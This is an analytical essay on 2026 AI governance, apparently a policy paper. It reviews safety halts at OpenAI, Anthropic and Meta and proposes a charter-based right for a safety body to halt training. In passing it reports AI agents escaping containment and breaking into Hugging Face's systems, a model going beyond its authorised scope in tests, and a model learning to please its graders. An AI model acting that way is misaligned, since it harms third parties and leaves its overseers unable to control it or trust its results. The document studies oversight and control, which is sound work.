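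Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is the year's best evidence that a developer's managers will give up a finished product for safety.

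OpenAI also changed who can stop a run in an emergency. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff had let suspicious activity continue. Under the new rule, OpenAI's monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams still report to management, which can change the rule.

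### What the Safety and Security Committee is known to have done

The SSC's role in the months before the Hugging Face break-in is still unknown. The committee may have heard nothing about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents, or it may have asked questions that never became public.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the break-in itself. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its security team had found the unusual activity. The California Department of Justice alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the department is right, management couldn't have warned the SSC in time to stop the attack.

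After the attack, OpenAI said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on its new controls and their impact. The SSC oversaw OpenAI's investigation, and OpenAI planned to take the results to the SSC and to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. The briefings informed the SSC about the July halt while OpenAI was still deciding which workloads could resume, but they don't show that the SSC chose the controls or approved each restart.

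OpenAI did not mention the SSC in either of its main posts about the August pauses. That omission is not strong evidence that the committee was inactive, because OpenAI does not normally publicise the committee's decisions. The committee's two formal requests for delay became public only through Kolter's court testimony. A company also has reasons to present a halt as its own idea, even when a committee demanded it.

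The committee probably made at least one important decision that autumn. It has a contractual right to approve safety decisions, so unless OpenAI broke the contract, the committee must have approved Astra's release or let it go ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee asked for changes first.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC less than three weeks before news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He may have influenced that decision, but poor test results alone could explain it.

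### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safeguards. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by its trust made up a majority of the board.

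A serious argument for the exception is that if a careful developer pauses alone, a careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first, which could make everyone less safe. But if every developer adopts the exception, none of them has to pause in a close race, when they have the strongest incentive to skip safety work. The exception therefore makes sense only if pausing alone would do little good, or if the developers can agree to pause together.

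Anthropic continued to halt work after weakening the promise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month. Training may have continued during the freeze. The company withdrew more than 10% of the environments until staff had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

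In February, staff found that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. This kind of halt does not require a trust or a board committee. It is close to ordinary quality control, because a model that cheats is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

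The summer pauses were a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped training them in its higher-risk environments. The blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's models struggled against OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. If so, Anthropic had no clear lead at the time, and the February exception would have excused it from pausing.

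The public learned of Anthropic's training pause late. On August 19, Anthropic was still saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, it disclosed its own pause, which was probably under way or only just over when Axios published, given when the incidents came to light and how long the pause lasted. Anthropic may have meant that its guardrails would prevent an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face. Even so, anyone relying on its public statements would have had a false picture of its training for most of August.

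Anthropic did not mention its trust or its board in the August post. The trust's directors could not have ordered these pauses alone, because an empty seat had left them without a working majority since May. They could have asked for a pause, or persuaded one more director to vote for it.

### Dario Amodei's promise to investors

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, its chief executive, Amodei, made a promise that sounds much stronger than the February policy. In a message published by Hindustan Times, he said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take whatever time it needed to be confident that they were safe and under human control. He added that neither business nor politics would sway the company.

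The two commitments conflict if a model in training looks dangerous while a rival is close behind. The February policy would allow Anthropic to continue, but Amodei's statement would require it to wait. He might reply that losing to a less careful rival is a safety problem unrelated to business pressure. That would let Anthropic keep its exception but leave investors and the public unsure when the company would wait.

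Anthropic's August post suggests another way to reconcile them, by distinguishing a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide agreement to slow down. Amodei may have been promising only that Anthropic would hold back particular models until they were safe. This would fit thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. This interpretation would not resolve the conflict with the February exception, which concerns the company's own development.

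Anthropic repeatedly halted work in 2026 without any outsider ordering it to, which makes Amodei's promise more believable. But it is a chief executive's promise, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a more specific one by revising its own policy. The trust's directors could strengthen it with a board resolution that forbids the company to continue a dangerous training run merely because a competitor is close.

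### Oversight in the background, or management's choice?

A safety body can affect decisions without giving orders. If OpenAI's managers expect the SSC to reject a model, they have little reason to propose releasing it. They could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason, and outsiders would have seen the same announcement either way. The informal delays that Kolter described support this possibility.

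Meta's delay is harder to explain this way. Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). No safety body at Meta could have forced him to wait, and Anthropic's trust had little immediate power to force a halt. Managers at both companies had other reasons to be cautious, including the risk of causing the next public break-in and attracting lawsuits or new laws.

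OpenAI had the same reasons to pause, so it may have done so without pressure from the SSC. Its halts were broader than those at the other two companies, which could be a sign of stronger oversight. But it had also suffered the most serious incident and would probably have done more to recover from it under any structure. With only three companies and so little known about Meta's delay, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

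The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a better test, because OpenAI needed a halt then and didn't order one. The company resumed its cyber evaluations within days of the server crash that its agents had caused. If management hadn't told the SSC about the warning signs, that would call for better reporting to the committee. If management had told it, the committee failed to stop the evaluations, which would call for different members or stronger powers. In both cases, oversight failed when management's judgment was wrong.

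Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Managers and staff who want to be careful can still fail to stop when they should, and a safety body is most useful if it can catch those mistakes.

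On the public evidence, managers' willingness to pause explains the 2026 halts better than any safety body's formal power, especially at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have influenced some of the company's decisions, and its records could show that it had more effect than OpenAI has disclosed. No safety body is known to have overruled managers who wanted to continue.

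California's lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). No court has tested the state's allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). If the state wins, a judge could restrict OpenAI's training even if the company's managers, directors and Safety and Security Committee all believed it was safe to continue.

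## Designs for an enforceable halt right

Most proposals for stricter oversight of AI developers would give a safety body more information but no power to stop anything. The few that would grant that power differ in how easily the company could revoke it.

### Auditors and evaluators

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that developers adopt a practice most listed companies already follow. Product teams manage the risks of what they build, specialists in fields such as compliance and security challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors work independently of senior management and report to the board. At an AI developer, they might notice that staff were dismissing warnings from automated monitors, as some reviewers did at Anthropic in 2026. Whistleblowers could also take concerns to the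 auditors.

Schuett admits that auditors would slow the company's work, could be captured by senior managers, and would need the skill to recognise a bad practice. Studies of other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But auditors have long dealt with fraud and have almost no experience with models that conceal their actions.

Outside evaluators can also tell the public what they find. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish some safety-relevant material because it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders study that material and publish their conclusions.

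Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

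Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Even with that access, an evaluator could only report a dangerous model and could not stop its training.

### Board committees and a supervisor

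Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check those controls, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company also promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and to set up an independent committee of its board. The committee receives the auditors' reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

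The reported terms don't let the committee order a halt to a release or a training run, though fixing a problem might require one. They also don't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. President Trump called the accord morally binding, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, has enough votes there to replace every member of such a committee.

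Fan and Nguyen would amend state corporate law to require a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, modelled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would require regular safety audits and recommend a compliance framework to the full board. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association publish a list of willing candidates, which would give an investors' trade body some influence over who supervises the companies its members fund. A bigger weakness is that the board could reject the committee's recommendations. Legislators could fix this by requiring the committee's approval for large training runs and releases.

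Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to proposing a real halt right. They would place a supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access and the authority to block the start of a training run above a computing threshold, the release of a model above a capability threshold, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so that none of them paid its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

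The list from Rosenbacke and his co-authors covers starting a training run but not continuing one, although they also suggest a short emergency stop. The supervisor would initially depend on a contract, and they concede that a developer facing the loss of years of work could withdraw from it, restructure or move abroad.

| Proposal | Information | Authority to halt | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
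| Schuett's internal audit | Reports to the board on risk management | None | The company's own rules |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access and published findings | None | Terms agreed with Anthropic |
| White House accord | Audit reports to a board committee | None stated | A voluntary promise |
| Fan and Nguyen's committee | Safety audits and expert advice | None; it makes recommendations | State law, if legislators adopt it |
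| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Employee access and records of decisions | Three listed acts | A contract, and later a statute |

### An illustrative halt right

The halt right described here is hypothetical. No developer has adopted it, and its numbers are assumptions. A nonprofit safety body holds one share in a developer, with no economic stake and no vote on ordinary business. Scientific academies and universities appoint the body's members for fixed terms. The developer's charter contains these terms:

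- The developer needs the body's consent to train any model with more than a stated amount of computing, and each consent lasts 60 days.
- The body can refuse consent only if a trigger listed in the charter has occurred, and it must name the trigger in writing. If a trigger occurs between renewals, the body can suspend its consent for ten days.
- The body has its own staff, who can inspect models, logs and incident reports. The developer pays for its first ten years in advance, including a reserve for lawsuits against the developer.
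- Nobody can amend these terms, merge the developer or transfer its models without the body's consent.
- A panel hears appeals within ten days, and the run stays stopped in the meantime. The developer and the body each choose one member in advance, and those two choose the third.

Because consent expires, the body can stop a run already under way, which an ordinary veto can't do. It can also suspend consent instead of waiting up to 60 days for the next renewal. If the body missed a renewal deadline, the run would pause, and the developer could ask the panel to restart it.

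The computing limit has to cover reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds written before developers used large-scale reinforcement learning would have missed the resulting models. He estimates that training methods become more efficient by around 400% a year, so a fixed limit would allow much more capable models within a couple of years. The charter should lower the limit on a schedule. It should also count all computing used to train the same model, including by subsidiaries and contractors, so the developer can't avoid the limit by dividing one large run into several small ones.

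Three triggers for a halt would cover most of the dangers discussed so far. The first is a finding that a model has concealed its actions or escaped its controls. The second is a model reaching a capability level without the safeguards that the developer's own policy required for that level when the training run began. Using the policy from the start of the run prevents managers from weakening the requirements partway through. The third is the developer's failure to provide evidence the body has asked for, or to finish investigating a serious incident, so a company could lose its permission to train if it hid bad news.

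The safety body would be inexpensive by the industry's standards. Forty staff at $1 million each per year, including overheads, would cost $40 million a year, or $400 million over ten years. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales, nearly 300 times the ten-year cost.

Delaware law probably allows a share that gives a safety body the right to halt AI training, since a charter can limit the board's power to manage the company. No court has ruled on such a share. A court could declare that the directors had no authority to continue a training run, but the run would continue until someone at the company stopped it. The safety body would therefore need lawyers ready to seek an emergency order.

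### A founder who objects

A founder with most of the votes could replace the whole board, but the new directors would still need the body's consent to train. The amendment clause stops him from abolishing the share or moving the model to another company he controls. If he told engineers to ignore a refusal, the body could seek a court order, and he would risk punishment for contempt by disobeying it.

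The developer could make defiance harder by programming its computing cluster to end a job when consent expires. Engineers could still remove that check, but they would have to do it deliberately and would leave evidence. None of these protections helps if the founder refuses to create the share.

### Investors who withhold money

The body's prepaid budget protects it from investors who want to cut its funding, but they could still refuse to fund the developer until the body gave in. The charter could forbid the body from considering the company's finances when it decides whether a trigger has occurred, much as OpenAI's charter forbids its directors from considering stockholders' profits when they decide safety questions.

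This protects the integrity of the decision but doesn't cover the developer's expenses. If a long halt bankrupted the company, creditors could try to sell its models to a buyer with no safety body. A bankruptcy court might approve the sale over the body's objection, because the consent right is attached to the developer's share and not to the model. Enough cash in reserve to fund the company through a long halt would reduce this risk, though investors may be reluctant to leave so much money unused.

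### Staff who leave

A mass resignation would be less effective against this right than the threat of one was in 2023, when it helped to reinstate Altman at OpenAI. The board needed employees to keep the company running, but a halted training run would stay halted even if every researcher left.

Staff could still leave to do similar work for another developer, and no charter can prevent that. The safety body's best protection is to give them a reason to wait. It would have to name the trigger on the first day of the halt, and the panel would rule within ten days. Researchers could also keep their salaries and work on smaller models. They might still leave if they thought the safety body was wrong or expected the halt to last for months.

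### A captured or mistaken body

Suppose the body mistakes a software fault for deliberate concealment and refuses consent. The developer appeals, and the panel considers only whether the trigger occurred. If it didn't, training resumes after no more than ten days. The appeal limits the delay from a single mistake, but badly written triggers could cause many mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that any threshold involves a trade-off, because a low one disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.

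Wrongly granting consent is more dangerous than wrongly withholding it, and the developer has no reason to appeal it. The charter should therefore let outside evaluators, or a stated number of the developer's own researchers, appeal a consent to the same panel. This would also help if the safety body had become too close to the company.

NASA's approach to checking safety-critical software is a useful test of independence: a separate team does the checking, with its own managers and budget. The safety body would meet all three conditions but would still depend on the developer for access. Many of its experts would have worked for AI companies or hope to do so later. Rosenbacke and his co-authors recommend making supervisors wait before they can join a developer, and recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. Because the body is a nonprofit, a state attorney general could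 also sue if its members abandoned its purpose. These measures make capture easier to detect but can't rule it out.

### A rival that does not stop

One company's charter cannot stop another company's training run, so whether a halt helps depends on the danger. If a developer's agents are likely to break into other companies' systems, stopping them prevents that harm whatever its rivals do. But if the main danger is that a careless rival will build a very powerful model first, halting alone could increase that danger.

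The halt right could let the body waive a trigger when a rival was close behind. This would repeat the exception Anthropic added to its safety policy in February 2026 and weaken the halt right in a close race. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead suggest that binding stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up. No company would then be bound before the others, but the public would have no protection from any of them until enough had signed.

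Joint halts also carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A developer's lawyers could advise against any agreement that ties the company's halts to a competitor's.

### Objections from accountability and investment

Critics of mission guardians, such as Fried and Reiter, could object that a handful of people chosen by neither investors nor the public would be able to stop a company worth a trillion dollars. This is a strong argument against an unlimited veto, but under the illustrative right, the body controls only large training runs, has to prove that a trigger occurred, and can lose on appeal. It can't choose the chief executive or decide what the company sells. Those limits don't make the body democratic, but the managers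 who would otherwise decide are also unelected.

Managers might also take less care once somebody else has to approve their work. After a disaster, they could point to the body's consent as proof that they had acted responsibly. The charter should say that consent doesn't excuse the directors or officers. A named executive could also sign each request and declare that she knows of no trigger. This resembles the proposal by Rosenbacke and his co-authors that every important step have a named decision-maker.

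Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company that an outsider can halt. A rough estimate of the discount is:

chance of a halt × fall in the company's value if it happens

If investors expect a 5% chance of a halt that would cut the company's value by a fifth, the discount is 1%, or $10 billion for a developer worth $1 trillion. The discount could be smaller, because some halts would prevent accidents that cost shareholders more. It could also be larger, because investors can't easily estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and lenders who finance data centres may insist on steady revenue.

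Anthropic's successful listing shows that investors will buy shares in a company with a safety body. It is weaker evidence that they would accept this design, because Anthropic's founders and employees can probably overrule its trust, whereas nobody could overrule the illustrative body while a valid trigger remained. A developer might therefore find it easier to raise money if it adopts the halt right while investors are competing to buy its shares, rather than after a crisis.

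### What a statute could add

A statute could impose a halt right on developers whose founders would never agree to one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions to replace their initial contract. If a developer needed a licence to train or sell large models in a country, it couldn't escape the rules by changing its charter. Legislators could also fill gaps in the illustrative right by allowing rivals to coordinate halts without breaking antitrust law, preserving the body's consent right in bankruptcy, and requiring cloud companies to cut off any run that lacks valid consent.

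Recent laws and bills focus on information. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, whose principles include internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. A developer could satisfy all three principles and still leave the decision to halt with its managers.

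Ball proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. A certifying body could make a halt right a condition of certification. Ball would also regulate the company instead of individual models, so the rules could cover internal deployments. But a developer that ignored a halt would lose only its certificate and the legal protection, and that protection matters less for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

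National laws still leave foreign rivals free to continue. Rosenbacke and his co-authors argue that rivals can check each other, citing the 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. Inspecting a data centre would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary computing on the same machines.
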